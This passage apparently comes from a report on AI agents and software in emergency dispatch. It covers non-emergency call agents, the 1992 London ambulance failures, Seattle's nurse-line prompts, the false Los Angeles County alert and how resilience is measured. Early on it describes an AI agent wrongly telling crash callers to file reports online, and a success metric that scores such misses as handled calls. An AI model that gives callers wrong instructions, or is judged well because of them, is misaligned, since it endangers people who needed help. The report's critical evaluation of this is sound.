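Early on, the Arkansas agent told some people who reported car crashes to file a report online. Summers said the county sends an officer to any car accident, so these callers should have reached a dispatcher. The software did not detect that the calls needed to be transferred, and the words Summers listed would have helped only if the caller had used one.

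Dispatchers report such errors to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer. This can correct a mistake once someone notices it, but neither Taylor nor the local reports mention an outside audit or give the number of crash callers who got the wrong instruction.

The headline measure of success was a 56% reduction in dispatchers' non-emergency call load over 30 days. The agent took nearly 5,000 calls and handled more than half of them without a dispatcher. But a caller who reported a crash, accepted the wrong instruction and hung up would presumably have counted as a call handled without a dispatcher, so an agent that misses more emergencies can score better on this measure.

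### San Diego County: the non-emergency line

The San Diego County Sheriff's Office introduced an agent called Hyper on its non-emergency line in March 2026. The office's communications coordinator told Figueroa (2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*) that Hyper processes the caller's whole statement instead of listening for keywords. If the agent cannot determine how to handle a call, or the caller asks for a person, the caller joins the queue for a 911 dispatcher.

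The agent can transfer a caller to the emergency line if it identifies an emergency, such as a crime in progress. Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the dispatch centre, told Government Technology that it can also move callers up the queue depending on why they are calling. This could help someone with an urgent problem who would otherwise wait behind people asking about jail visits or gun permits.

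An agent that interprets whole statements can recognise emergencies when the caller uses no trigger word, but its mistakes are harder to predict. It might miss a serious problem that the caller plays down, such as when a man politely asks for advice about a neighbour he has not seen for a week. The rule sends uncertain cases to a dispatcher, so the greater danger is a call that the agent misinterprets without any sign of uncertainty. The agent also redirects callers to other agencies, and a mistake about the location could send an urgent caller to the wrong one.

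According to Police1, the sheriff's office and its data services staff tested the agent themselves for six months. They gave it tens of thousands of recorded calls and tried to confuse it. They then let it answer real calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, and eventually a few hours, while staff watched and could intervene. They left it on around the clock only after it had performed well during the 12 busiest hours of the day. This is the most detailed test any of the three agencies has described, but the accounts include no error rate.

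The office judges success mainly by diverted calls and waiting times. In the first week, the agent diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from 911 dispatchers. Motorola Solutions claims 71% for the same office, but it credits its own product rather than Hyper and gives a February launch date. The two figures may therefore describe different systems or measures.

Callers who still needed a dispatcher spent an average of 128 seconds on hold on one Tuesday in March, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. A single day is a poor basis for comparison because one large incident could change the result. The 128 seconds also seem to leave out the conversation with the agent. If that conversation averaged more than 83 seconds, these callers took longer to reach a dispatcher, on average, than callers had the year before.

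### Handing a task from a person to software

The same steps apply in reverse when a person hands a task to software. For example, a dispatcher who has kept an ambulance back to cover a remote area has to enter the reason before the assignment software takes over, or the software may send the ambulance elsewhere.

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, have worked on ways to settle such matters before an emergency begins, including team design patterns and work agreements. A team design pattern is a reusable description of who does what in a team of people and software, what the arrangement requires, and its advantages and disadvantages. A work agreement is an explicit commitment between two team members about what one of them must, may or must not do.

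Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx (2021), in *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, compared three patterns for software that predicts how a cloud of dangerous gas will spread:

- An informing agent shows the current and predicted situation.
- An advising agent also recommends an action and explains why, and the firefighter accepts or declines.
- A deciding agent chooses an action and carries it out.

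In an online survey, 19 firefighters with leading roles worked through scenarios involving a chlorine spill and a sulphur dioxide release. Of these, 74% would let the deciding agent warn colleagues inside the danger zone by itself. The same share wanted only advice on whether to alert the public. Beuker and colleagues suggest that firefighters give up control more easily when a decision has less effect on citizens' safety. The disruption from a false alarm may also matter, since a crew can step back for a few minutes much more easily than a town can shelter indoors.

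The firefighters' jobs may also affect what they want to hand over. Five of the 11 hazardous-materials officers rejected the software's advice to alert the public, compared with one of the eight commanders and policy makers. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, P ≈ .18). The survey also measured preferences without the pressure of a real incident, so it does not show which pattern leads to better decisions.

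In *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, Leijnse (2021) applied work agreements to a weather change that endangers a firefighter. The agreements specify whom the software notifies, what kind of notification it sends, and whether a task passes from the firefighter to a robot. Leijnse consulted 13 firefighters and 11 TNO researchers and ran the agreements in a computer simulation. Leijnse concluded that agreements tailored to the user would probably improve team performance, but did not test them with crews at real incidents.

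The same idea could work for a drone. A crew searching a riverbank might agree beforehand that if the water rises above a set level, the people withdraw and the drone takes over the search, so nobody has to negotiate the handover while the water is rising. The team leader would get a spoken alert, and the drone would need approval to leave the area.

A work agreement can only cover conditions that somebody anticipated. The New Orleans rule is in effect such an agreement, since it lets the agent answer under two conditions and requires it to hand back to a person every caller who does not say yes. The rule suits an ordinary crash well, but the software has little to distinguish a crash from an attack with a vehicle. A written agreement could still have prevented the confusion in San Diego by stating that dispatchers never need the agent's permission.

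### What services should count

The number of calls an agent handles does not show whether the right callers reached a person. Four other measures would:

- **Missed transfers:** the share of calls needing a person in which the agent did not transfer the caller.
- **Unnecessary transfers:** the share of transferred calls that the agent could safely have completed.
- **Time to a person:** the time from the start of the call until a dispatcher speaks, including the conversation with the agent.
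- **Repeated information:** the number of questions the caller has to answer twice, apart from quick confirmations.

A service needs to report missed and unnecessary transfers together, because a software agent could avoid all missed transfers by sending every caller to a dispatcher. It should also report how long callers wait for a person, both on average and in the slowest 5% of calls, because the average can be good even when a few callers wait a very long time.

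Missed transfers take the most work to count. Reviewers have to listen to a random sample of the calls the agent completed alone and check whether the callers rang 911 soon afterwards. In Craighead County, 56% of 5,000 calls would be about 2,800 such calls. If reviewers listened to 300 of them and found no missed transfers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 28 callers.

The table shows what the three agencies have made public, in their own statements or through the press.

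| Measure | New Orleans | Craighead County | San Diego County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed transfers | None claimed in the first three months; no number of calls | Some admitted; no count | No figure |
| Unnecessary transfers | None claimed in the first three months; no number of calls | No figure | No figure |
| Time to a person | No figure | No figure | Average time on hold for one day |
| Repeated information | No figure | No figure | No figure |

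Even an agency that publishes much more detail leaves these measures out. Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* reports 74,601 automated interactions in Arlington County, Virginia, between May 2024 and February 2025. Callers there can opt out at several points and join the queue for a call-taker. But the paper does not report how many did so, how long they then waited, or how many of the people who were texted a link still needed a call-taker.

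## What went wrong in systems already in use?

The two best-documented failures, in London in 1992 and Los Angeles County in 2025, both began largely with wrong or missing location data. London staff had just lost the means to correct it, and staff in Los Angeles County could not see the error until the alert had gone out to the public. In Seattle, software has prompted dispatchers during live calls since December 2023, but nobody has shown whether this helps or harms patients.

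### London, 26 and 27 October 1992

Before 1992, London's ambulance control room worked on paper. A call-taker wrote the details on a form, a conveyor belt carried it to a collection point, and an allocator for one of three divisions chose an ambulance. The new computer-aided dispatch system was meant to automate most of this. The software would propose an ambulance, and the call-taker could send it if it was within 11 minutes of the patient. An allocator would choose only in the remaining cases. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), no other British emergency service had tried to automate so much.

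The authority that oversaw the ambulance service also commissioned the inquiry, which could be a reason to doubt its findings. But the three investigators came from outside both organisations, and they criticised the authority for accepting bland assurances about the project.

The software needed each ambulance's location and availability. A tracking system supplied the location, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. Both sources were unreliable. Radio black spots blocked some messages, crews sometimes pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle, and an error in a formula made the system fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

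For much of 1992 the service coped with these errors by using only part of the system. The software recorded calls and printed them out. In each division, an allocator, a radio operator and a dispatcher worked together and could correct a vehicle's status or choose a different ambulance from the one proposed.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, the service changed nearly all of this at once. It removed the paper records, rearranged the control room, merged the three divisions into one, separated the allocators from the radio operators, and used only the ambulances that the software proposed. The service knew of 81 unresolved faults and had classed two of them as faults that would stop the system from functioning in real operations.

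The morning began quietly, and staff could deal with the errors. As the number of incidents grew, the errors started to feed on each other:

1. The system had the wrong location or status for some ambulances.
2. It therefore sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent one that was not the closest. Some free ambulances appeared to be busy, which left fewer to choose from.
3. Each mismatch produced an exception message, a notice asking staff to sort out a problem. The software also put incidents that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list.
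4. The growing queues slowed the computers, and messages scrolled off the top of the screen before anybody dealt with them. Exception messages that staff had not resolved generated more exception messages.
5. Allocators took longer to find an ambulance and confirm that it was suitable. While an allocator had a vehicle selected, nobody else could assign it.
6. Patients waited longer, so callers rang again to ask where the ambulance was. There were too few call-takers, and the average time before somebody answered peaked at about 10 minutes.
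7. Frustrated crews may have pressed the status buttons in the wrong order more often, or responded in a different vehicle. This made the data worse, and the loop started again.

The fourth step explains why the queue could grow suddenly. If each exception message leads to *g* more on average, the total is the original number divided by (1 − *g*). In a hypothetical case with 100 original messages, the total is 200 if *g* is 0.5 and 1,000 if *g* is 0.9. If *g* reaches 1, the queue will not stop growing on its own. A control room can therefore seem to be coping until staff fall slightly further behind, and then quickly lose control.

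Some attempts to help made things worse. Staff were told to keep voice communication to a minimum. More assignments then reached the crews' terminals, but without radio conversations, nobody corrected the wrong or duplicate ones. At one point somebody cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

### Was it the software or the way people used it?

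South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry found that the two days had not been unusually busy, as the ambulance service's managers had suggested they were. Crews carried fewer emergency patients on each day than the October average. The failure itself caused much of the apparent surge in calls, and after an adjustment for repeat calls, the number was only 6% above average.

Managers also blamed crews for deliberately misusing the equipment. The investigators found no direct evidence of this, but thought a little misuse had probably occurred and had caused no more trouble than the faulty transmissions.

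The inquiry concluded that the computer system "did not fail in a technical sense" during the 48 hours of chaos that The Independent reported. It was slow at times but mostly did what its designers had intended, and the design required almost perfect information. The newspaper wrote that the system "collapsed", which is a fair description of the service that patients received, but press accounts give the impression that the computers stopped.

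The software worked the same way before and during 26 October, so the new working arrangements must have mattered a great deal. Nobody can say how much, because the launch also expanded the software's role to choosing ambulances for the whole of London, without staff routinely overriding its choices. If the service had changed one division at a time, with paper still available, it would have learned which change caused the trouble.

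There had been plenty of warnings. Most of the potential suppliers had questioned the timetable, and minutes from June 1991 noted that six months was short for a project that would normally take about 18. In March 1992 an internal review recommended a full test of the communications network under heavy traffic. The service's board had asked for this review but never received it.

### London, 4 November 1992

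The second failure was a true computer crash. Staff had been using the half-manual arrangement again since the afternoon of 27 October, with extra call-takers, and it had worked reasonably well. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system slowed and then locked up, and restarting the workstations did not help.

About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left a piece of code in the system. Every time the system sent out a vehicle, this code used a small amount of the server's memory and did not release it, until none was left. A short test would probably have missed this fault, since the system worked normally until then.

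A standby server should have taken over but did not, because the supplier had set up the switch for the complete, paperless system. The October failure had pushed the service into using printers that it had added as a temporary measure in January. People could manage this way of working much better, but nobody had tested what would happen if the server failed while the printers were in use.

The human fallback worked. Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure no calls had been lost, then used paper, telephone and radio. Disruption was minimal, partly because the crash happened at a quiet time. The same crash on a busy afternoon would have tested the fallback much harder.

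### Did the London failure kill anyone?

The inquiry did not find that the October breakdown had caused any deaths. Reports claimed that it might have led to 20, and a trade union said that the untested computer had directly caused patients to die. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority, coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them. Those cases go back almost a year before the launch, so 26 is not the number of deaths from the two days in October.

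Later accounts often leave this out. For example, Middlesex University's *The London Ambulance Service* gives "Loss of life" as the effect in a list of failed software projects and links to the inquiry report, which does not support that claim.

The delays may still have harmed patients. Coroners rule on individual deaths, and it is hard to prove that a particular patient would have lived if the ambulance had come sooner. Their cases also exclude patients who survived with worse injuries. A better test would compare the survival of seriously ill patients on those two days with survival on ordinary days, though two days might include too few such patients to settle the question. The delays certainly caused distress. The investigators also noted that the service had repeatedly responded too slowly in earlier years.

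### Seattle's nurse line

In Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti listens to every 911 medical call that the fire department handles. An earlier Corti product detected cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen trial, but the Seattle version detects calls that seem suitable for a nurse. It then sends the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer to a nurse line in Texas.

Nearly all the public information about this comes from *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation. The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the software only to check completed calls. It started the live prompts in December 2023 to help dispatchers identify suitable calls more consistently.

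The department didn't tell callers that software was analysing their calls, and it posted no notice on its website. It confirmed the practice only in late May 2026, two months after the newspaper began asking. The city had not assessed the software under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of some technologies that observe or analyse people. Officials put the annual cost at about $260,000 but could not explain in detail what they were paying for.

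The department's main answer is that dispatchers have the ultimate authority over each call. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, said that they face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. He also said that patients' confidential information was safe and that the department would be open about its use of AI from now on. Corti said that its software supports trained dispatchers and does not replace their judgement.

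One result suggests that dispatchers do not simply obey the prompts. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, had hoped the prompts would even out how often different dispatchers used the nurse line, but they did not. If everyone had followed every prompt, the differences should have shrunk. This is weak evidence, since dispatchers may also differ in the calls they receive.

### What harm has the Seattle software caused?

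There is no public evidence that a prompt has harmed anyone, but the nurse line itself raises serious concern. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, manages the line. Callers transferred there may wait hours for an ambulance because the usual response-time limits do not apply, and the city does not track these waits.

In 2022 Pamela Hogan called 911, and the dispatcher sent her to the nurse line. She waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance, never received care, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing. The live prompts played no part in this, because they began in December 2023. But the relaxed response times that applied to her call remain in place, and a wrong prompt could now cause another caller to wait as long.

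A 2024 press release from Corti quoted Sayre crediting the technology with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line. The department later told Beekman that the increase was 32%, and Corti added that it was in line with the department's protocols. Neither figure shows whether the right patients were transferred. Suppose transfers rose from 100 to 132 after the prompts were introduced, with the same number of calls. If the prompts caused the whole increase, about one in four of the later transfers would not have happened without them. Those 32 callers could be people who avoided an unnecessary ambulance, people who needed one urgently, or a mixture.

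Lombard said the department had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes. To measure this, the department would have to follow the patients. It could count how many of those it transferred later needed an emergency ambulance or a hospital bed, and compare this with the number before the prompts were introduced. Randomly hiding some prompts, as the Copenhagen researchers did with their warnings, would be better because it would separate the effect of the software from other changes.

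Sayre nevertheless told a symposium in 2025 that "we have now validated that this AI system can work", and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. A wrong prompt on those calls could delay life-saving treatment, a greater risk than with minor problems, where a prompt mostly affects how long someone waits for help that may not be urgent.

Mayor Katie Wilson and Bob Kettle, who chairs the city council's public safety committee, promised to look at the nurse line again after the newspaper's earlier reports, but they had not acted by mid-June 2026. Kettle declined to comment on the AI, saying he needed to "do some due diligence". The mayor's office said it was developing rules for the city's use of AI.

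Several University of Washington researchers commented on the software, but their comments are not an evaluation. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, thought it was unclear whether the software was good or bad for callers and wanted to know much more. Ryan Calo, a law professor, said that a person whom the system had wrongly diverted from 911 had a right to know how it happened. Such a caller would currently have no reason to suspect that software had been involved.

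### The Los Angeles County alerts

On 9 January 2025, two days after deadly wildfires broke out, Los Angeles County staff prepared an evacuation warning for people near the new Kenneth Fire. At 3:56 p.m. the warning went to phones across the whole county, which has about 10 million residents.

The county uses software from Genasys to write alerts and choose where to send them. The software passes the alerts to IPAWS, a federal system that sends them on to the mobile networks. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), the outline of the evacuation area did not reach the federal channel for phone alerts, and the software did not warn staff that it was missing. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that the report found officials had coded the alert properly.

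Genasys believes that a network disruption stopped the outline from uploading, but Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that nobody had managed to reproduce the error. More careful staff would probably not have caught the problem, since the county said it knew of no obvious sign of one on the operator's screen before the alert went out.

Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds. Cancelling should keep an alert from reaching more phones, but it does not tell people who already received it that it was wrong. The correction came about 22 minutes after the first message, according to CNN's review of the alerts, published by KEYT. For most of that time, people far from the fire had an official warning to be ready to evacuate and no official message on their phones contradicting it.

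The alert's wording was a matter of procedure rather than software. The alert said that an evacuation warning "has been issued for your area" but did not name the fire or any place. The office of Congressman Robert Garcia called this vague and said that better wording and a time stamp would have reduced the confusion. In its defence, the county pointed out that phone alerts are limited to 90 or 360 characters, depending on the version. But the message was only about 320 characters long, so the longer version had room for "Kenneth Fire" and the names of the two communities at risk, Calabasas and Agoura Hills. The wording did not cause the alert to reach the wrong people, but it left them with no easy way to tell that it was not for them.

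Many people then received the same alerts again. 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* quotes a county email saying that unwanted county-wide alerts continued through the night, even though staff had no active alerts in the system. In April the county said that phone infrastructure coming back online after power cuts had most likely caused the repeats. The May congressional report rejected downed cell towers as the cause and blamed overloaded networks, alerts without unique identifiers and long alert durations. Under either explanation, the repeats were a separate fault from the missing outline.

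The county switched to a fallback the next day. Its staff chose the area and wording, and the state's warning centre sent the alerts through different software. The county went back to Genasys on 30 January, after the company had added safeguards, including a notice to the user when an alert is about to go to the whole county.

Asking the operator to confirm an alert that has no outline is probably better than blocking it automatically. A block would have prevented the false alarm, but people close to the fire might then have received no warning. Confirming takes a few seconds and works in both situations, as long as the requests are rare enough for operators to read them.

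The false alert was separate from the late evacuation warnings in the Eaton and Palisades fires, which killed more than 30 people. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that an outside review traced those delays to a lack of resources and outdated alert policies. The review does not mention the Kenneth Fire error. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that a county official told reporters the review covered only the other two fires.

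### Comparing the cases

| | London, October | London, November | Seattle | Los Angeles County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault began | Wrong data about ambulances, in a design that needed almost perfect data | Faulty code on the server | No fault shown | The alert area did not reach the federal channel |
| How it spread, or could spread | Wrong assignments, exception messages and repeat calls reinforced each other | The server's memory ran out and the whole system stopped | A wrong prompt could lead to a transfer and a long wait | One message went to the whole county |
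| Who could have noticed | Allocators, if they had kept their paper and their contact with radio operators | Hardly anyone before the system slowed down | The dispatcher during the call; the nurse or a reviewer afterwards | Staff, but only after sending |
| Fallback | Return to the half-manual arrangement on the second day | Paper and radio; the standby server did not take over | The dispatcher can ignore the prompt | Cancellation and correction, then the state's system |

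The software in these cases automated different stages of the response. Seattle's analyses a call, London's chose an ambulance, and Los Angeles County's carried out a decision people had already made. In Seattle and London, staff could see the software's suggestion before acting on it. But London's staff were supposed to use only the ambulances the software proposed, and they had lost the paper records that helped them spot mistakes. Seattle's dispatchers can ignore a prompt, which should make their system safer, but only if they have enough time and information to recognise when a prompt is wrong.

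The speed of the failure also affected what staff could do. The London loop took hours to build up, so returning to the old arrangement on the first morning could have limited the damage. In Los Angeles County the alert had its effect within minutes and no fallback could have undone it, so the only protection was a check before sending.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) groups the risks of working with AI into six clusters, including mental overload, badly calibrated trust and unclear accountability, and describes how one risk can lead to another. For example, people who have too much to check may take shortcuts and trust the software too much.

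This explains only part of what happened in London. Staff were overloaded and missed important messages, but most of them expected the software to fail rather than trusting it too much. They followed its proposals because the new arrangement gave them little choice. Better calibrated trust would have made no difference unless they could also override the software.

Unclear accountability fits the Seattle case better. The dispatcher is formally responsible for the transfer, the ambulance contractor manages the nurse line, and Corti supplies the prompt. If a patient deteriorates while waiting, each can point to a step that worked as intended, and the city does not measure the wait. The taxonomy adds little to the Los Angeles County case, where the main problem was a missing piece of data that triggered no warning. Ahmed and colleagues also acknowledge that the causal links between their clusters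 are largely untested, so fitting a case doesn't confirm them.

### How often do such systems fail?

Case reports cannot show how often these systems fail, because people write them after something has gone wrong and rarely count the times the same system worked. Los Angeles County comes closest to giving a total, saying that it sent "dozens" of phone alerts without incident during the January fires. If it sent 50 alerts and one failed, the failure rate was 2%, but with a single failure the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 11%. Even that interval assumes that conditions were similar each time, which is doubtful if a brief network problem caused the error.

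The reports also include little information about how many people the systems helped. Genasys complains that the investigation and the press ignored how much faster its software had made evacuation notices. The company has an interest in saying so, but the county describes the earlier method as slow and prone to errors. Staff drew each area by hand and moved files between systems. A fair comparison would count the mistakes and delays under both methods.

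The same is true of London. Staff found the computerised call-taking and address finder mostly reliable, and the old paper system relied on people's memory to spot duplicate calls. The inquiry still recommended that the service continue to plan for computer-aided dispatch, but in stages and with tested backups.

Some failures are also much more likely to become public than others. Everyone in Los Angeles County with a working phone could notice the false alert, but a wrong transfer to the nurse line in Seattle may look like any other transfer in the records.

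## What does resilience mean here, and how is it judged in exercises and real operations?

When London's dispatch system crashed on 4 November 1992, staff switched to paper and radio with little disruption. This would count as resilience under some definitions, but others would exclude it because the staff used a familiar method at a quiet time of night. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and no study seems to have shown that a good score on any of their methods of measuring it predicts a better response to a later emergency.

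### Competing definitions

Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, groups the many uses of the word around four ideas:

- **Rebound:** returning to normal after a disturbance.
- **Robustness:** absorbing a disturbance without losing performance.
- **Graceful extensibility:** stretching to keep working when a surprise pushes the system to its limits, instead of suddenly breaking down.
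- **Sustained adaptability:** keeping the ability to adapt to future surprises as conditions change.

Woods (2018) writes in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that resilience engineering, which he and Erik Hollnagel helped to found, mostly studies how systems stretch and adapt. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) adds that resilience is a capability for future action, not a state a system can reach. If so, a dispatch centre that has never had a bad outage has not yet shown that it is resilient.

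In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, Hollnagel defines a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance so that it continues to perform as required. He divides this into the abilities to anticipate, monitor, respond and learn. Robert Hoffman and Peter Hancock define resilience more narrowly, as the capacity to change when events push a system beyond its known competence.

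A hypothetical outage shows how much the choice of definition matters. A dispatch centre normally assigns an ambulance two minutes after answering an urgent call.

- At 2:00 p.m. the dispatch software freezes, but the screens still show each ambulance's last position.
- At 2:06 a dispatcher notices, and at 2:10 the supervisor decides to switch to paper. By 2:15 everyone is using paper forms, as they have practised. Assignments now take four minutes.
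- At 2:30 a coach crash brings in more calls than staff can handle on paper. The supervisor asks a neighbouring centre to take the less urgent calls and tells crews to radio their positions every 10 minutes. Nobody has practised either. Assignments take five minutes.
- At 3:00 the software comes back, and by 3:20 assignments take two minutes again. The centre never reviews the outage.

| Definition | Was the centre resilient? |
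|---|---|
| Rebound | Yes, performance returned to normal |
| Robustness | No, assignments took at least twice as long |
| Graceful extensibility | Yes, staff found extra capacity when paper was no longer enough |
| Sustained adaptability | One outage can't show this, but the lack of a review is a bad sign |
| Hollnagel's four abilities | Partly: staff responded well and had prepared for an outage, but they noticed it late and learned nothing from it |
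| Hoffman and Hancock | Yes, but only because of what staff did after 2:30 |

If a standby server had taken over at 2:00, the centre would have been robust, but nobody would have learned whether staff could cope without their usual tools. The server would probably still be a good investment, because most callers benefit more from software that keeps working than from staff who improvise well.

Woods's idea of stretching and Hoffman and Hancock's definition lead to the same conclusion here, but they can differ. If the supervisor had called in off-duty dispatchers under an existing plan, the centre would have stretched its capacity without changing how it worked.

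Son, Sasangohar and Peres try to combine several of these ideas in *Redefining and Measuring Resilience in Emergency Management Systems*. Their definition, which they had not yet validated, includes responding to different kinds of disruption, recovering quickly, losing little performance and using resources efficiently. The efficiency requirement is questionable because a centre that keeps two spare dispatchers for emergencies looks inefficient on ordinary days.

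*Investigating resilience in emergency management* (Son, Sasangohar and colleagues, 2020), a review of 55 studies, found similar disagreements throughout the field. Some definitions include preparation, while others cover only what happens after a disruption. Some require the disruption to be unexpected. Resilience is also rarely measured. Only eight of the studies reported quantitative results, while 37 used qualitative methods such as observation and interviews.

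In their work on incident management teams as joint cognitive systems, Son and colleagues propose some measures without claiming that any of them is resilience itself. One is recovery time, which they divide into the time to perceive a problem, decide what to do, act, and regain control. In the invented outage, these steps took 6, 4, 5 and 65 minutes. Staff took 15 minutes to switch to paper and spent 10 of them noticing the failure and deciding what to do, so an alarm for frozen screens would probably help more than further practice with the forms.

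Son and colleagues would also track which resources a team has requested, deployed, kept in stock and ordered, because a team can seem to be coping well until it sends out its last ambulance. They call these measures "for" resilience rather than measures "of" resilience, because acting faster or using fewer resources does not always make a response better.

### Work as planned and work as done

In an emergency, people often work differently from the way procedures describe. Researchers call the described way work-as-imagined and what people actually do work-as-done. The gap can cause harm, as when London crews took a different vehicle from the one the system had assigned. It can also help a response succeed when the plan does not fit the situation.

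Son, Sasangohar and colleagues say in *Analyzing work-as-imagined and work-as-done* that many studies describe the gap between how work is imagined and how it is done in a narrative, which makes teams hard to compare. One team's narrative may describe a clever improvisation and another's a missed message, even if both happened in both teams.

Interaction Episode Analysis is an attempt to solve this problem. Researchers record a team at work and collect all the exchanges about one subject, such as the location of a shelter, into an episode that runs from the first mention to the last. For each exchange they code:

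- who started it and who received it
- which tool they used, such as paper, a telephone or a computer
- when it began and ended
- what people said or did.

### Two teams and the same tornado

Son, Sasangohar and colleagues (2020) tried the method on two exercises from the training courses they had observed in Texas, in *Evaluation of work-as-done in information management of multidisciplinary incident management teams*. Both teams faced the same scenario, a tornado in an invented city. Each exercise lasted about two hours and 20 minutes, and staff playing outside roles fed in more than 200 pieces of information. Of the 90 trainees in the two courses, 71 took part in the study.

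The researchers found eight episodes, six of which occurred in both exercises.

| Subject of the episode | Exchanges, first team | Exchanges, second team | Minutes, first team | Minutes, second team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report from the field | 14 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Emergency medical centres | 32 | 195 | 74 | 110 |
| Injuries and damage | 222 | 198 | 94 | 109 |
| Joint information centre | 10 | 26 | 4 | 95 |
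| Evacuation point | 71 | 104 | 16 | 60 |
| Possible gas leak | 19 | 50 | 9 | 8 |

More communication sometimes led to better information. When a field observer reported a possible gas leak, the second team checked with the fire branch before adding it to the shared event log. Its entry named the building and the cause, a ruptured gas line, while the first team's entry gave only the street names. The second team had more than twice as many exchanges as the first but finished slightly sooner.

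In other cases, the extra exchanges achieved little. The second team spent 55 of them trying to find names for two medical centres that everyone else called "north" and "south". A high number of exchanges may mean careful checking or confusion, so the number cannot serve as a score.

The length of an episode is also a poor measure. The second team's discussion of the joint information centre, which coordinates announcements to the media, seems to have lasted 95 minutes, but people talked about it for less than four minutes. Late in the exercise, confusion about the centre's location delayed the end of the episode by more than an hour.

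Some of the differences may come from gaps in the recordings. Not everyone agreed to wear a voice recorder, and people in three planning section roles wore one only in the second exercise. One of these roles, in the information and intelligence unit, had the largest part in the exchanges about the medical centres. The first team may have had similar conversations that no voice recorder picked up, although the cameras could have caught some.

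Coders agreed on 72% of the codes for the first exercise and 74% for the second. These percentages include agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the coders would have agreed on 30% of the codes by chance, 72% agreement would give a kappa of (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or 0.6. A kappa of 0.6 is good enough to describe broad patterns but not to rank two similar teams.

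The content of the exchanges is more useful than the counts. The researchers found 40 examples of problems or of people adapting to them. The most common problem, with 17 examples, was combining several pieces of information. In the first exercise, the event log listed 90 patients at one location and 30 and 56 at the two medical centres. The team needed more than 90 exchanges to sort this out.

People also invented small solutions. The head of the second team's situation unit could not keep up with entering reports into the log, so he put a plastic box next to his computer where colleagues could leave reports without interrupting him. Such a solution would be easy to miss in a study that measured only speed.

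In *A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding Resilience of Incident Management Teams*, Son (2021) compared the exercises with the plan by interviewing seven people who design or teach the courses and using their answers to describe how each episode should have gone. The teams differed partly because some important exchanges the instructors expected never took place, while others they did not expect did. The comparison depends on the quality of the instructors' expectations, so a team that finds a better way than its instructors would still appear to depart from the plan.

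The method takes a lot of work. The teams also used ordinary office equipment, not software that gives advice. With only two teams, researchers cannot tell whether the differences come from the members' experience, their way of working or luck. Researchers would learn more if they ran the same exercise with several teams that used advisory software and switched it off halfway through.

### What responders remembered from Hurricane Harvey

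Hurricane Harvey flooded large parts of Texas in 2017 and made many plans unworkable. *Orchestrating through Whirlwind*, by Son, Sasangohar and colleagues, draws on interviews with 10 government emergency staff who had responded to the hurricane. The staff came from several incident management teams and had an average of 22 years' experience.

Areas normally rely on mutual aid, in which neighbours send help when one of them runs short. During Harvey, many of the neighbours were flooded too. One interviewee's service took about 3,000 emergency calls from a neighbouring area whose 911 centre could not cope, and these led to 457 water rescues outside its own area. Passing calls to another centre, as the supervisor decided to do in the invented outage, would likewise work only if that centre still had capacity.

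Teams also improvised changes to their plans. They opened schools as shelters, brought in food trucks and had field crews hand out food and water. When they could not carry out all the rescues themselves, some officials asked residents to bring their own boats. Incident plans normally leave out such volunteers because their credentials are hard to check. The officials simplified the process by asking each person only for their name, phone number, location and what they could offer.

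One interviewee thought the decision to use residents' boats saved more lives than any other. That is plausible, but the study does not count the rescues or the volunteers who got into trouble. The interviews show what kinds of adaptation are possible, but they cannot show which team adapted best, because the interviewees came from different teams and described different problems.

The interviewees both planned ahead and improvised. They moved equipment into place before the water cut off the roads, and some fire departments had prepared better because of floods in 2015 and 2016. In Hollnagel's terms, they anticipated and learned as well as responded. One interviewee also insisted on training with pencil and paper because "technology always fails".

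### The Resilience Analysis Grid

Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid is a set of questions about the four abilities, which staff answer about their own organisation, usually with ratings. For the dispatch centre in the invented outage, the questions might be:

- **Anticipate:** When did the centre last consider what could stop its software?
- **Monitor:** How would staff know that the positions on the screen were out of date?
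- **Respond:** Which failures have a prepared response, and how soon can staff start it?
- **Learn:** What changed after the last outage?

The centre would do well on the question about responding and badly on those about monitoring and learning. Separate answers would be more useful to a manager than a single verdict. Averaging them would let the strong answer offset the weak ones, but even an excellent response is of little use if nobody notices the failure.

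The method's main weakness is its reliance on self-reports, as Son and colleagues point out. A manager may rate the centre highly for learning because it writes a report after every outage, while a dispatcher who has never seen one of those reports rates it poorly. It would help to ask both, report the disagreement, and then check their answers in an unannounced exercise.

### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method

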